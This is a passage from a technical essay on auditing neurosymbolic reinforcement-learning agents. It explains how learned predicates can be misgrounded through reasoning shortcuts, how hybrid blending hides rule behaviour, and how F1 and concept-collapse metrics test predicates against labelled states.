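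A rough calculation suggests why they might not be. The Skiing test compares the positions of two objects. If each object is independently missing 5% of the time, at least one is missing in 1 − 0.95² ≈ 10% of frames. When both are present, and each horizontal position has an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 pixels, the error in the distance between them has a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 pixels. At a true distance of 20 pixels, the test "more than 15" is then false about 12% of the time. A decision tree takes a different branch whenever that happens, whereas a network's output may change only slightly.

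### Names chosen before training

Some predicates are named before a function is trained to compute them. *GRAIL*, for example, uses reward to train the valuation functions behind named spatial relations. Unless somebody checks separately, the game score is the only evidence that such a function matches its predicate's name.

If a language model wrote the function, the function was not trained, so the evidence for that row is the code itself. *BlendRL* used GPT-4o in this way, and the conference poster for SCoBots, by Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, lists a language model as an alternative to a human expert for supplying relations. An auditor can run the code on a few made-up states. Testing one state with the objects touching and one with them far apart would have exposed the fault in the printed `close_by`. That the rules, names and functions seem to fit together is weaker evidence,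 because the same model wrote all three and may have made the same mistake throughout. The auditor also has to confirm that the printed code is the code that ran.

In *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (October 2026), Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues trained their predicates with much more supervision than a reward. Their system learns to recognise things such as `agent`, `wall` and `lava` in each cell of a small grid world, and then plans a route. It learns from images, a few labels per recorded episode (for instance, whether the agent ever reached the goal) and a complete set of rules about how the world works. One rule is that the agent is never inside a wall. They then compared the learned predicates with the true contents of the cells.

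When the system calculated "and" and "or" with a method based on multiplying truth values, F1 was almost perfect with only 50 training episodes. When it used the minimum for "and" and the maximum for "or", it failed to learn the predicates at any training size, up to 3,200 episodes. Both versions had the same names, rules and labels, so an inventory without the evidence column would have identical entries for a system that recognises lava and one that doesn't, apart from a technical note about the logic.

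These results depend on favourable conditions. Andreoni and colleagues assume that the rules are complete, that a single image shows everything relevant, and that actions have no random effects.

### Predicates that nobody named

Other systems let a network learn its own features, then make them discrete by rounding them to true or false or sorting them into clusters. Andreoni and colleagues point out that the variables in such discrete models have no predefined meaning. After training, researchers have to work out what the variables mean, for example with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a known concept from them.

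Baugh, Dickens and Russo (2025), in *Neural DNF-MT*, offer a good case for an inventory because the same system uses both kinds of predicate. Its policy is a network with a layer of "and" nodes followed by a layer of "or" nodes, and truth values run from −1 (false) to 1 (true). An "and" node with inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ computes

tanh( w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + β ), where β = max|wᵢ| − (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)

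After training, software rounds the weights to −6, 0 or 6. With two inputs of weight 6, β is 6 − 12 = −6. If both inputs are true, the sum is 6 + 6 − 6 = 6, and tanh turns this into almost 1. If one is false, the sum is 6 − 6 − 6 = −6, and the output is almost −1. The node behaves like "and", so the software can write it as a rule. A weight of −6 becomes "not", and a weight of 0 drops the input.

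Most of the experiments give the policy symbolic observations, so the meaning of each input predicate is known. In a corridor task, the inputs are the agent's position number or the walls beside it. In Blackjack, 44 true-or-false inputs represent the player's total, the dealer's card and whether the player has a usable ace. The name `hand(18)` is correct because the environment's code sets that predicate's value.

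A well-grounded predicate can still be hard to understand. In a taxi-driving task, each input corresponds to one of 500 state numbers. One condition in an extracted policy is true unless the state is 16, 97, 123, 136 or 479. State 97 means that the taxi is in row 0 and column 4, the passenger has location code 4 and the destination has code 1. Anyone can decode the state numbers with the published formula, but few readers will see what the five states have in common.

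Door Corridor is the only experiment with learned predicates. The agent has to turn right and then pass through three doors. It observes a 3 × 3 grid of the cells in front of it, with one code for the object in each cell (wall, door, goal and so on) and another for whether it is open or closed. Baugh and colleagues describe these observations as image-like, but they are not pixels. An encoder network turns the codes into 16 invented predicates, with names such as `a_3`. The encoder and policy learn together from reward, and an extra term in training pushes each predicate towards fully true or fully false.

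Of 32 training runs, 26 learned to finish the corridor, and 25 of those produced a working set of rules. An extracted rule looks like this:

`action(toggle) :- a_3`

To find what `a_3` means, a solver searches for the smallest set of raw observations that can define it. Baugh and colleagues call the result "a possible set of definitions", and other definitions may fit too. The corridor never changes and the best route takes eight actions, so a trained agent sees at most eight different views when choosing its actions. Any two definitions that match on the views the agent has seen fit equally well, even if they would differ in a corridor with another layout.

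They do have some further evidence. They changed the task so that the agent had to toggle the goal instead of stepping onto it, rewrote the rules by hand, and got an agent that finished in the fewest possible steps without retraining. A second change also worked. It would be hard to make such edits without a fair idea of what the predicates detect. But both variants use the same corridor and observations, so the edits don't show much about new layouts.

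Their mathematical proof shows that the rounded network and the written rules always give the same truth values, but a footnote excludes invented predicates. The proof also starts from the truth values that the encoder produces, so it doesn't cover the encoder. Rounding can also change the policy. In Blackjack, the share of states in which the preferred action differed from a reference strategy rose from 20% to 28% when software extracted the rules. An auditor should therefore find out whether the deployed agent runs the rules or the original network.

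*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) leaves even more to training. A reward machine is a small diagram of a task's stages, such as fetching one item and then another. Symbols for what the agent has just encountered determine the moves between stages. The system learns both the diagram and the network that recognises the symbols, from positions or 64 × 64 images, by trying to predict the reward. The symbols have no names. If we swap symbols 2 and 4 in both the network and the diagram, every predicted reward stays the same. With five symbols, there are 5! = 120 equally good ways to number them, so their names have to come from something other than the reward.

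Dewidar and Umili told the system how many symbols the task really had, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. The rewards they report from training were generally higher than those of the baseline recurrent networks, but that doesn't show what any symbol stands for. A separate neural network, not the diagram, chooses the actions, using the current stage as one of its inputs.

Ajith and Chamzas (2026), in *STRIPS-WM*, use a different method to learn unnamed predicates for robots that plan how to rearrange objects. A network sorts images into discrete states. A solver then assigns a row of true-or-false values to each state so that simple rules can explain which actions are possible and what they change, and a classifier learns to predict those values from images. They note that many assignments may satisfy the constraints, and they prefer the one with the fewest unexplained observations and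 then the shortest rules. But those preferences do not distinguish a predicate from its opposite. If a predicate is true in one solution when a cup is on the table, another solution with rules of the same length has it true when the cup is not. Since the predicates can also be reordered, five of them allow 2⁵ × 5! = 3,840 equally good versions.

### The inventory filled in

| System and predicate | Who chose the name | What computes the value | What trained it | Evidence |
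|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCoBots, distance to flag over 15 | Researchers | Distance formula on positions from game memory | Nothing for the formula; tree-fitting set the 15 | Readable code; two object readers agree closely |
| Grandien and colleagues, the same kind of relation | Researchers; OCAtari labels for objects | Distance formula on detected positions | Image reconstruction and motion, for the detector | Comparison with OCAtari: good in Boxing and Pong, poor in Skiing |
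| *BlendRL*, `close_by` | GPT-4o | Python function | Nothing | Readable code, which has the wrong sign as printed |
| *GRAIL*, spatial relations | Fixed before training | Learned valuation function | Reward | Score alone, unless someone tests the values |
| Neural DNF-MT, `hand(18)` | Researchers | Environment's own code | Nothing | True by construction |
| Neural DNF-MT, `a_3` | Nobody | Encoder on a 3 × 3 grid of codes | Reward | A possible definition; two successful edits |
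| Reward machine, symbol 2 | Nobody | Network on positions or images | Prediction of reward | Training reward |
| Andreoni and colleagues, `lava` | Researchers | Network on images | Episode labels and complete rules | F1 against the true cells |
| *STRIPS-WM*, predicate 1 | Nobody | Classifier on images | Values chosen by a solver | Success at planning |

An auditor with limited time should start with the rows where a person gave the predicate a familiar name, a network computes its value, and the only evidence that the name fits is that the agent performs well.

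### When a neural network supplies part of the action

The second gap is that an inventory of predicates covers the whole policy only if the rules choose every action. In a hybrid policy such as *BlendRL*, a neural network also helps choose the action, and it has no predicates to list.

Suppose the policy mixes the two sets of probabilities, with a blending weight of 0.7 on the network:

P(action) = 0.7 × P_network(action) + 0.3 × P_rules(action)

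If the rules give jumping a probability of 0.90 and the network gives it 0.10, the agent jumps with probability 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.34. Someone who reads only the rules would expect it to jump nine times out of ten.

The rules supply 30% of the mixture, so no change to them can move the probability of any action by more than 0.30. Even if the rules give jumping a probability of 1, its final probability can be anywhere from 0.30 to 1, depending on the network. Similarly, if a network has a weight of 0.7, a proof that the ambulance's rules always stop for pedestrians guarantees only a 30% chance of stopping at each step. If the software instead always takes the more probable of two actions, the network can override the rules by giving the other action a probability above about 0.71, because 0.7 × 0.714 ≈ 0.5.

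Blending also makes misgrounded predicates harder to notice from the agent's behaviour. Reversing `near_enemy` lowered the invented agent's probability of jumping by 13 percentage points. When the rules have a 30% share of the blend, the same fault lowers it by only about 4 points. An auditor should therefore test the predicates directly rather than infer their accuracy from the agent's actions.

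There is a good reason to build hybrids. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge in the NUDGE paper that the rules can approximate a neural policy only if someone supplies a sufficiently expressive set of predicates. Grandien and colleagues describe *BlendRL*'s mixture as a way to cope when the necessary concepts are unavailable. If the mixture works as intended, the network will matter most in situations for which nobody wrote a predicate, which is where the inventory is least informative.

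The network should therefore have its own row, with its blending weight recorded. If the weight varies from state to state, the auditor should log it at each step rather than record only an average. An average of 0.7 could mean that the network has a 70% share in every state, or that it makes every decision in 70% of states and none in the rest. The auditor should also report the weight separately for the states that matter most, such as those with an enemy close by.

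## Working out which wrong meanings training would have rewarded

In several rows of the inventory, the only evidence that a predicate matches its name is the agent's score. An auditor can judge how strong that evidence is without looking inside the network, by listing the wrong meanings that would have earned the same score. A top score is good evidence that the predicates are right if there are no such meanings, but weak evidence if there are dozens.

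Reward depends on the states the agent visits and the actions it takes there. If f is the extractor and β the rule layer, the agent's action in state s is β(f(s)), and the environment never receives the predicate values. If another extractor f′ gives β(f′(s)) = β(f(s)) in every state, the agent behaves the same and collects the same reward with either one, so more training can't separate the two.

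Marconato and colleagues analyse this with a map α from the true predicate values to the values the extractor reports. For example, if only a fire is near but the extractor reports only an enemy, α sends "fire only" to "enemy only". For a correct extractor, α is the identity map, which leaves every combination of values unchanged. A reasoning shortcut is any other map that some extractor could learn and that still leads to the right output for every combination that occurred in training (the support).

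### Counting the shortcuts of the jumping agent

The invented agent has the rules `jump :- near_enemy` and `jump :- near_fire`. To keep the count simple, each predicate is either true or false, and the agent jumps if either is true and walks otherwise. Suppose also that, in every visited state, jumping earns more reward than walking if an enemy or a fire is near and less if neither is, and that the agent has learned to choose the better action.

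Two predicates have four combinations of truth values. A map assigns one of four reports to each combination, so there are 4⁴ = 256 maps. The table shows which reports lead to the right action.

| True situation | Right action | Reports that produce it | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither near | walk | neither | 1 |
| Fire only | jump | fire only, enemy only, both | 3 |
| Enemy only | jump | fire only, enemy only, both | 3 |
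| Both near | jump | fire only, enemy only, both | 3 |

The choices are independent, so 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps preserve every action. One is the intended map. The other 26 are shortcuts, including the plain swap, the merged extractor that reports every danger as an enemy, and a map that reports "both" for a single danger and "fire only" when both are near.

The general formula, which Marconato and colleagues take from their earlier work, is

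number of shortcuts = Σ_α 1[ β(α(g)) = β\*(g) for every g in the support ] − 1

Here g is a true combination of predicate values, β\* gives the right output for it, and β is the rule layer, which in this setting is correct and fixed. The bracket equals 1 if the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over every map that the extractor could learn, and the −1 removes the identity map.

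Only some papers subtract the identity from the count, so 27 in one paper and 26 in another can describe the same task. Marconato and colleagues do subtract it, but they then write that a task admits shortcuts when the count is greater than 1, when the threshold should be 0 after the subtraction.

The number of maps that preserve every action grows quickly. Each group of M combinations that lead to the same output multiplies this number by Mᴹ, which gave the earlier 3³ = 27. With a third danger and a third rule, seven of the agent's eight combinations lead to jumping, so 7⁷ = 823,543 of the 8⁸ (about 16.8 million) possible maps preserve every action.

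Soft truth values can give a wrong meaning an advantage over the correct one. With an enemy right beside it and no fire, a correct extractor outputs about 1 and 0, and the invented agent jumps with probability 0.69. An extractor that outputs 1 for both raises this to 0.70, because the soft "or" adds a little when both rules apply. Jumping is the right action here, so reward slightly favours the extractor that sets both predicates to true at any danger.

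### Four things that change the count

Marconato and colleagues identify four factors in the formula: the rules, the support, the training objective and the family of maps that the extractor can learn. Each affects the count for the jumping agent.

The rules determine which combinations lead to the same output. Suppose the agent must also throw a stone exactly when an enemy is near, using the rule `throw :- near_enemy` and the same extractor. Then `near_enemy` has to be right in every situation. The extractor must also report a lone fire correctly, since the agent has to jump without throwing. When an enemy is near, the agent jumps and throws regardless of `near_fire`, so that predicate can take either value. This leaves two choices for "enemy only" and two for "both near", which gives 4 maps. One is correct, and the other three are shortcuts that get `near_fire` wrong only when an enemy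 is near.

The support matters because training doesn't constrain the report for a combination that never occurs. If an enemy and a fire are never near at the same time in training, the report for "both near" can be anything, and the count rises to 1 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 36. In 9 of these maps that report is "neither", so an agent that played perfectly in training would walk into the first enemy it met beside a fire.

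Whether more data helps depends on the rules. In one example from Marconato and colleagues, a network has to read handwritten digits but gets feedback only on their sums. If it sees only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, it can read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 to the training set eliminates every wrong reading. No extra data can do this for the jumping agent, because 26 shortcuts remain after it has seen all four situations.

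As well as rewarding good actions, the training objective can require a second network to work out the true situation from the predicate values. The extractor then can't give two situations the same values, which rules out the merged extractor. "Neither" must still map to itself, but the other three situations can take the remaining three sets of values in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways, one of which is the swap.

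Finally, an extractor's design can make some maps impossible to learn. Suppose `near_enemy` is computed from the enemy's position alone and `near_fire` from the fire's position alone. Each predicate can then track its own object, reverse it, be always true or be always false. This gives 4 × 4 = 16 maps, and only the identity preserves every action. But this design relies on the object detector to identify which object is the enemy. If the detector swaps the two types, the predicates' meanings are swapped again.

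| Conditions for the jumping agent | Maps that preserve the actions | Shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| All four situations occur | 27 | 26 |
| Enemy and fire never near together | 36 | 35 |
| All four occur, and the agent must also throw at enemies | 4 | 3 |
| All four occur, and reports must differ between situations | 6 | 5 |
| All four occur, and each predicate sees only its own object | 1 | 0 |

The formula assumes that the extractor treats all states with the same true combination alike. A real network might instead report enemies on the left as enemies and enemies on the right as fires. This blend of the 27 maps isn't itself one of them, but it earns the same reward. Marconato and colleagues report that if the count of shortcuts is zero, blended shortcuts are impossible too, provided that the rule layer meets a condition called extremality. Roughly, splitting probability between two combinations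 that lead to different outputs must never make an output more probable than putting all of it on one of them would. Layers based on probabilistic logic meet this condition.

### When the agent chooses its own training data

In supervised learning, someone assembles the training set beforehand, and an auditor can tabulate which combinations it contains. A reinforcement-learning agent gathers its data by acting, so the combinations it encounters depend on its policy, which depends on predicates that are still being learned.

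If the jumping agent learns early in training that it is safe to wait for enemies to leave before approaching a fire, it never sees an enemy and a fire together from then on, and 36 maps fit its experience. If it then settles on a route without fires, it sees only "neither" and "enemy only", and 1 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 maps fit. An agent that learns to avoid all danger sees only "neither", and 64 maps fit. Its predicates can be almost meaningless because it plays so cautiously.

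Early, clumsy episodes may have covered more situations, but many training algorithms discard old episodes, and a network can lose distinctions that its recent data no longer requires. The auditor therefore needs a record of which combinations occurred at each stage of training, since a recording of the finished agent shows only what it visits now. The set of combinations the agent encounters can also change after training, because an edited rule or a new level may send it into situations it had learned to avoid.

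Reward is also weaker feedback than a label. A label gives the right output for one input, whereas reward is only a number that often arrives many steps later and reflects many actions. If an enemy and a fire are both present and the agent loses a life whether it jumps or walks, it learns nothing about the predicates from that situation. The count is 36, as if the situation had never occurred. An auditor estimating the support should therefore include only the situations in which the choice of action affected the return.

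### Perfect actions with arbitrarily bad predicates

Marconato and colleagues also present a theorem, which Yang and colleagues proved in 2024, on how far predicate errors and output errors can diverge. It uses knowledge complexity, which is the number of predicate combinations that the rules make incompatible with the correct output, averaged over the outputs that occur in the data. If there are N combinations, this average is at most N − 1, and it reaches that value only when every output that occurs is compatible with exactly one combination.

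The theorem states that if the knowledge complexity is below N − 1 and the extractor can learn any function, then some extractor has zero output error while its predicate error grows without limit. For the jumping agent, N is 4. Jumping is incompatible with one combination and walking with three. If jumping is right in a quarter of states, the knowledge complexity is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.5

which is below 3. In fact it is below 3 whenever the agent ever has to jump, so the theorem applies.

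"Without limit" refers to the theorem's measure of error, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the extractor gives to the true combination. If a swapped extractor gives the truth a probability of 1% in a state with a lone enemy, its error in that state is 4.6. At one in a million the error is 13.8, and it grows without bound as the probability approaches zero. The share of states with a wrong predicate can't exceed 100%, and for the swap it is the share in which exactly one danger is near. The theorem therefore allows the extractor to be both wrong and extremely confident. It shows that such an extractor exists, but not that training will find it.

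If the extractor is restricted, accurate outputs can guarantee accurate predicates. Marconato and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Wang and colleagues that covers a single network applied to each part of the input separately, such as one digit at a time. The result also requires the rules to give a different output when all the parts have one value than when they all have another. The jumping rules meet this requirement, since "neither" leads to walking and "both" to jumping. For k parts, as the output error rate approaches zero, the predicate error rate is at most a constant times the k-th root of the output error rate.

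This guarantee weakens quickly as k grows. Ignoring the constant, if 1% of outputs are wrong, the bound on predicate errors is about 10% for two parts and 32% for four. Even in this favourable case, an auditor cannot infer from 99% correct actions that the predicates are also 99% correct.

### When training also sets the rules

So far the rules have been correct and fixed, so only the extractor could be wrong. If training also sets the rules, an error in the predicates can cancel an error in the rules. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-Based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) use the term "joint reasoning shortcut" for cases where the predicates, the rules or both are wrong but the outputs on the training data are right.

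Suppose training can switch each of the jumping agent's two rules on or off. With both rules on, the same 27 maps work. With only `jump :- near_enemy` on, `near_enemy` must be true at any danger and false otherwise, while `near_fire` can take either value in all four situations. That gives 2⁴ = 16 maps, and another 16 work with only `jump :- near_fire` on. In total, 59 combinations of active rules and map produce perfect play. In all 16 cases where `jump :- near_enemy` is the only active rule, the agent jumps at every fire, although someone reading that rule would conclude that it ignores fires.

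If training can choose any action for any combination of predicate values, the number of pairs rises to 216. Bortolotti and colleagues would accept eight of these, including the intended one, and count the other 208 as joint shortcuts. They treat predicates as anonymous until after training, so they accept a pair whose predicates have swapped places or switched true for false, as long as the rules compensate. But if the names were chosen before training, only the intended pair matches them, and the other 215 would mislead a reader.

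To see whether real systems fall into these traps, Bortolotti and colleagues trained several on images of two handwritten digits. The label said only whether the sum of the digits was odd. A system can get every label right by reducing each digit to odd or even, so the data provides no reason to tell a 3 from a 7. For a version with only the digits 0 to 4, they put the number of ordinary shortcuts at 64 and joint ones at about 100,000. (Such totals depend heavily on what the extractor and the rules may do. With one network that reads each digit separately and a free choice of rule table, a hand count gives 179 and more than 40 million.)

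The table shows F1 scores for four of the systems. DeepProbLog, which combines a neural network with probabilistic logic, received the correct rules. Deep Symbolic Learning learns its predicates and a table of rules together. The concept bottleneck predicts digits and feeds them to a simple learned layer.

| System | Rules | Labels | Predicates | Rules, when fed true digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
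| DeepProbLog | given | 0.99 | 0.43 | not applicable |
| Deep Symbolic Learning | learned | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Same, with probabilistic logic | learned | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| Concept bottleneck | learned | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |

Bortolotti and colleagues matched the learned predicates to the true digits as well as they could before scoring them, so a different ordering of the digits alone doesn't explain the low predicate scores. The learned rules also did hardly better than a coin toss when given the true digits.

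The same systems did much better when the label was the sum itself, a task that provably has no shortcuts if the network reads each digit separately. On this task, Deep Symbolic Learning scored 0.96 on labels, 0.98 on predicates and 1.00 on rules. This suggests that the earlier task caused the failures, since the systems could learn digits when the labels required it. On pictures of a few simple objects, sorted into three classes by a logical formula, label scores were 0.99 while predicate scores ranged from 0.19 to 0.25.

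Bortolotti and colleagues also tested a concept bottleneck outside its training support, by training it on every kind of digit pair except an even digit followed by an odd one. Its label score was 0.99 on the kinds of pairs it had trained on and 0.01 on the missing kind. Guessing would have scored far higher than 0.01, so the network had evidently learned a definite rule that fails on the missing pairs. One candidate rule converts each digit to 0 if it is even or 1 if it is odd, then subtracts the second value from the first. This correctly gives 1 for odd-then-even pairs and 0 for pairs of the same parity, but it wrongly gives −1 for even-then-odd pairs.

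Supplying the correct digits during training raised the score on the missing pairs only to 0.40. Also training the rule layer on which label belonged to which digits raised it to 0.97. Correct predicates don't guarantee correct rules, so an auditor who has confirmed every predicate still has to check how the learned rules behave on combinations missing from training.

Most policies that learn rules and predicates together are exposed to this problem, because reward is usually the only feedback for both. A good action earns the same reward whether it came from a correct rule with correct predicates or from two errors that cancel. Examples include the corridor agent with 16 invented predicates and the reward machine that learns both its diagram and its symbols. The original NUDGE is less exposed because its valuation functions are hand-written, so training can't change what the predicates mean,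 even if it gets the rules wrong. Replacing those functions with networks trained on the same reward removes that protection.

### Shortcuts that no amount of data removes

*Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) studies an earlier kind of reward machine. The agent has the task diagram from the start, and training sets only the network that recognises the symbols, again by predicting rewards. The agent moves around a grid with a pickaxe, a gem, a door and a lava cell. There are five symbols, one for each item and one for an empty cell.

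In one task from this line of work, the agent must reach the pickaxe and the gem, in either order, before the door, and always avoid the lava. Because the order doesn't matter, the diagram treats the pickaxe and the gem alike, and if the network swaps their labels, every predicted reward stays the same. Marconato and colleagues note that such swaps don't hurt the agent on this task, because the relevant items remain distinct, but can do harm when the learned symbols are reused in other tasks. For example, an agent with swapped symbols will go to the pickaxe when its new task is "fetch the gem".

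Umili and colleagues wanted to find the shortcuts that would remain even if the agent experienced every possible sequence of events. They call these shortcuts unremovable because they depend only on the task. With five symbols, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 maps that replace each symbol with one of the five. Their algorithm starts with all of these maps and tests each on sequences of one symbol. If the original sequence and its renamed version produce different rewards, the algorithm discards the map. It then tests the remaining maps on longer and longer sequences.

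Sequences can be of any length, so the algorithm needs a rule for stopping. It stops extending a sequence once the original and the renamed version have both reached stages that the task can never leave, because later symbols can't change either stage. It also skips any symbol that leaves both versions at their current stages. When no sequence is left to extend, the remaining maps are the unremovable ones.

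In the paper's main example, the agent must visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order, and its reward rises with each new visit. These three symbols can exchange places in 6 ways. The gem and the empty cell have no effect on the task, so each can map to either itself or the other, which gives 4 combinations. There are therefore 6 × 4 = 24 maps, including the identity.

Umili and colleagues ran the algorithm on two classes of task. In the first, the agent had to visit items, sometimes in a fixed order. In the second, it also had to avoid some items.

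| Task class | Surviving maps, out of 3,125 | Their algorithm | Brute force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits only | 27.3 ± 17.8 | 0.6 seconds | 435 seconds |
| Visits and things to avoid | 6 ± 2 | 0.2 seconds | 400 seconds |

These counts include the identity, so the average numbers of actual shortcuts are 26.3 and 5. The 27.3 is unrelated to the 27 for the jumping agent, which came from different maps on a different task. The harder tasks have fewer shortcuts because their rules distinguish between more of the items.

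Umili and colleagues describe the counts as relatively low, while Marconato and colleagues, writing about the same work, call the number of shortcuts extremely high. Both descriptions are fair. Fewer than 1% of all maps remain in the first class, but 26 wrong maps for every right one is a lot for someone who wants to trust the symbol names.

The count doesn't measure how easily training finds any of the surviving maps. If the agent is rewarded only for completing the visits, the same 24 maps survive, because complete data still rules out all the others. In practice, though, failed episodes then provide no information, and a success shows only that the last item was one of the three that matter. Umili and colleagues therefore gave intermediate rewards based on how many stages remained. With these, the agent earned nearly as much reward as one that knew the true symbols, especially when it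 observed its coordinates instead of images. This is good evidence that the method helps the agent learn the task, but weak evidence that it learned the true symbols, because an agent with any of the surviving maps could earn the same rewards.

### Software that looks for shortcuts

Counting by hand soon becomes impossible, since four true-or-false predicates already give 16¹⁶ maps, or about 18 billion billion. Marconato and colleagues describe a tool called countrss that avoids listing them. It writes the conditions on a map as one logical formula whose solutions are the maps that preserve the outputs. A solver then estimates the number of solutions, with a guarantee that the estimate is probably close.

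To keep the formula manageable, countrss assumes that the extractor handles the underlying concepts separately. This assumption can hide many shortcuts. If each of the jumping agent's predicates may depend on only one of the two dangers, though possibly the wrong one, there are 36 maps. Only the identity and the swap preserve the actions, so the count is 1 shortcut instead of 26. It excludes the merged extractor, whose `near_enemy` depends on both dangers. A low count from such a tool is therefore trustworthy only if the real network has the separation that the tool assumes.

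Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, present a newer way to check whether any shortcuts exist. They treat the task as assigning a label to each network output, under rules that restrict which labels fit together. Their software first confirms that the intended labelling satisfies the rules, then forbids that labelling and searches for another. If it finds none, the rules allow only the intended meaning.

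One of their examples shows why a search is safer than trying a few likely swaps. Three outputs should mean 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require each to be one more than the output before it, with 0 following 2. Exchanging any two labels breaks a rule, so an auditor who tested only swaps would find nothing wrong. But the wrong assignments 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 both satisfy the rules.

The problem is coNP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case. On eight benchmark tasks, however, each search took at most a little over half a second, although Takemura and colleagues stopped searching after 10,000 alternatives, a limit that two driving tasks reached. They built the rules for these and two other tasks from only 2 to 8 made-up samples per task, so a real training set might leave fewer alternatives. Finding no alternatives with a handful of samples would be conclusive, because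 more data can only remove alternatives.

By default, the search considers only labellings that use every label exactly once. In a task with the digits 0 to 4, suppose the training sums are 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The default search finds no shortcuts, but without the restriction it finds two. One of them maps 2 to 3, 3 to 2 and 4 to 3, so the last two sums become 3 + 2 and 3 + 3, and the digits 2 and 4 share a label. An auditor worried about merged predicates should therefore switch the restriction off.

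All of these tools need information that the auditor of a learned policy may not have.

| Tool | What someone has to supply | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| countrss | Rules, true predicates and their possible values, combinations in the training data | Approximate number of shortcuts |
| Umili and colleagues' algorithm | Full diagram of the task, with the reward at each stage | Every map that no data can rule out |
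| Takemura and colleagues' search | Explicit rules, list of outputs and labels, intended labelling | Any other labelling that fits |

For a policy trained on reward, the hardest item to supply is the correct action for each combination of true predicates, because nobody wrote it down and the reward function rarely makes it obvious. An auditor can instead use the trained policy's own rules and count the maps that would leave its actions unchanged. This shows which misreadings the auditor can't detect from the agent's behaviour. But if training also set the rules, the count leaves out joint shortcuts, in which a different set of rules would have worked just as well.

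None of the three tools examines the trained network. They can show that 26 wrong meanings would have earned the jumping agent full reward, but checking whether its extractor has one of them requires states where the positions of the enemies and fires are known.

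## Measuring predicates against labelled states

An auditor can find out what `near_enemy` detects without looking inside the network, by running the extractor on states where the enemies' positions are known and comparing its output with the truth. The test requires a written definition of the predicate, a sample of correctly labelled states, and a cut-off that turns soft truth values into yes or no.

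### Perfect play with both predicates wrong

Suppose the invented jumping agent has two predicates, defined as "an enemy is within 20 pixels" and "a fire is within 20 pixels". It jumps if either is true and walks otherwise. An auditor labels 1,000 states, and with either of the faulty extractors below, the agent chooses the right action in all of them.

| True situation | States | Right action | Swapped extractor reports | Merged extractor reports |
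|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither near | 600 | walk | neither | neither |
| Fire only | 150 | jump | enemy only | enemy only |
| Enemy only | 200 | jump | fire only | enemy only |
| Both near | 50 | jump | both | enemy only |

A confusion matrix sorts the states by what is true and what the extractor reports. For the swapped extractor, the two predicates have these matrices:

| | Reported true | Reported false |
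|---|---|---|
| `near_enemy`: enemy near | 50 | 200 |
| `near_enemy`: no enemy near | 150 | 600 |
| `near_fire`: fire near | 50 | 150 |
| `near_fire`: no fire near | 200 | 600 |

`near_enemy` is right in 650 states, so its accuracy is 65%. Its recall, the share of real cases it reports, is 50/250 = 20%. Its precision, the share of its reports that are right, is 50/200 = 25%. F1 combines the two:

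F1 = 2 × 50 / (2 × 50 + 150 + 200) ≈ 0.22

`near_fire` has the same accuracy and F1. The recall of `near_enemy` is what matters for a proof that the agent jumps at every enemy.

Accuracy can be much higher than this when a predicate is rarely true. If the four situations occurred 960, 20, 15 and 5 times, the swapped `near_enemy` would have an accuracy of 96.5% but an F1 of only 0.22. A predicate that was never true would have an even higher accuracy, 98%.

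The merged extractor is harder to catch from one predicate alone. Its `near_enemy` has a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.77, which a lenient auditor might accept as a decent detector with some false alarms. Its `near_fire` has an F1 of 0. The table of all four situations shows that the false alarms are fires. Ten predicates have 1,024 combinations, too many for a readable table, but the auditor can tabulate just the predicates that lead to the same action, since those are the ones that training is least likely to separate.

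If nobody named the predicates before training, someone has to pair each one with a known concept before scoring it. Bortolotti and colleagues mention Hungarian matching, a standard algorithm that finds the best overall pairing. An auditor shouldn't score named predicates this way, because the matching would raise the swapped extractor's F1 from 0.22 to 1.00. But running it as a second step is a quick way to discover a swap.

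### Counting the combinations in use

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, introduced a measure called concept collapse, for extractors that lump different situations together:

collapse = 1 − p/m

Here m is the number of combinations of true predicate values in the test set, and p is the number of combinations that the extractor outputs at least once. The merged extractor outputs only "neither" and "enemy only", so its collapse is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The swapped extractor outputs all four combinations, so its collapse is 1 − 4/4 = 0. A correct extractor has the same score, so collapse does not detect the swap. Marconato and colleagues warn of the same problem with a network that reads every handwritten 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

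The formula also ignores how often each combination occurs. If the merged extractor reports "both" in one state out of 1,000, its collapse falls from 0.5 to 0.25. However, an auditor can count p without labels. If an agent with ten predicates reports only six combinations in a varied game, something is probably wrong.

The benchmark results show why collapse is not enough on its own. Each system below had the correct rules and learned its predicates only from the final answers. The system Logic Tensor Networks uses fuzzy logic, in which truth comes in degrees.

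| Task and system | F1 on answers | F1 on predicates | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of two digits, DeepProbLog | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Patterns of coloured shapes, DeepProbLog | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Patterns of coloured shapes, Logic Tensor Networks | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Synthetic driving scenes, DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Synthetic driving scenes, Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.81 |

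On the coloured shapes, Logic Tensor Networks had no collapse at all and still got most of its predicates wrong.

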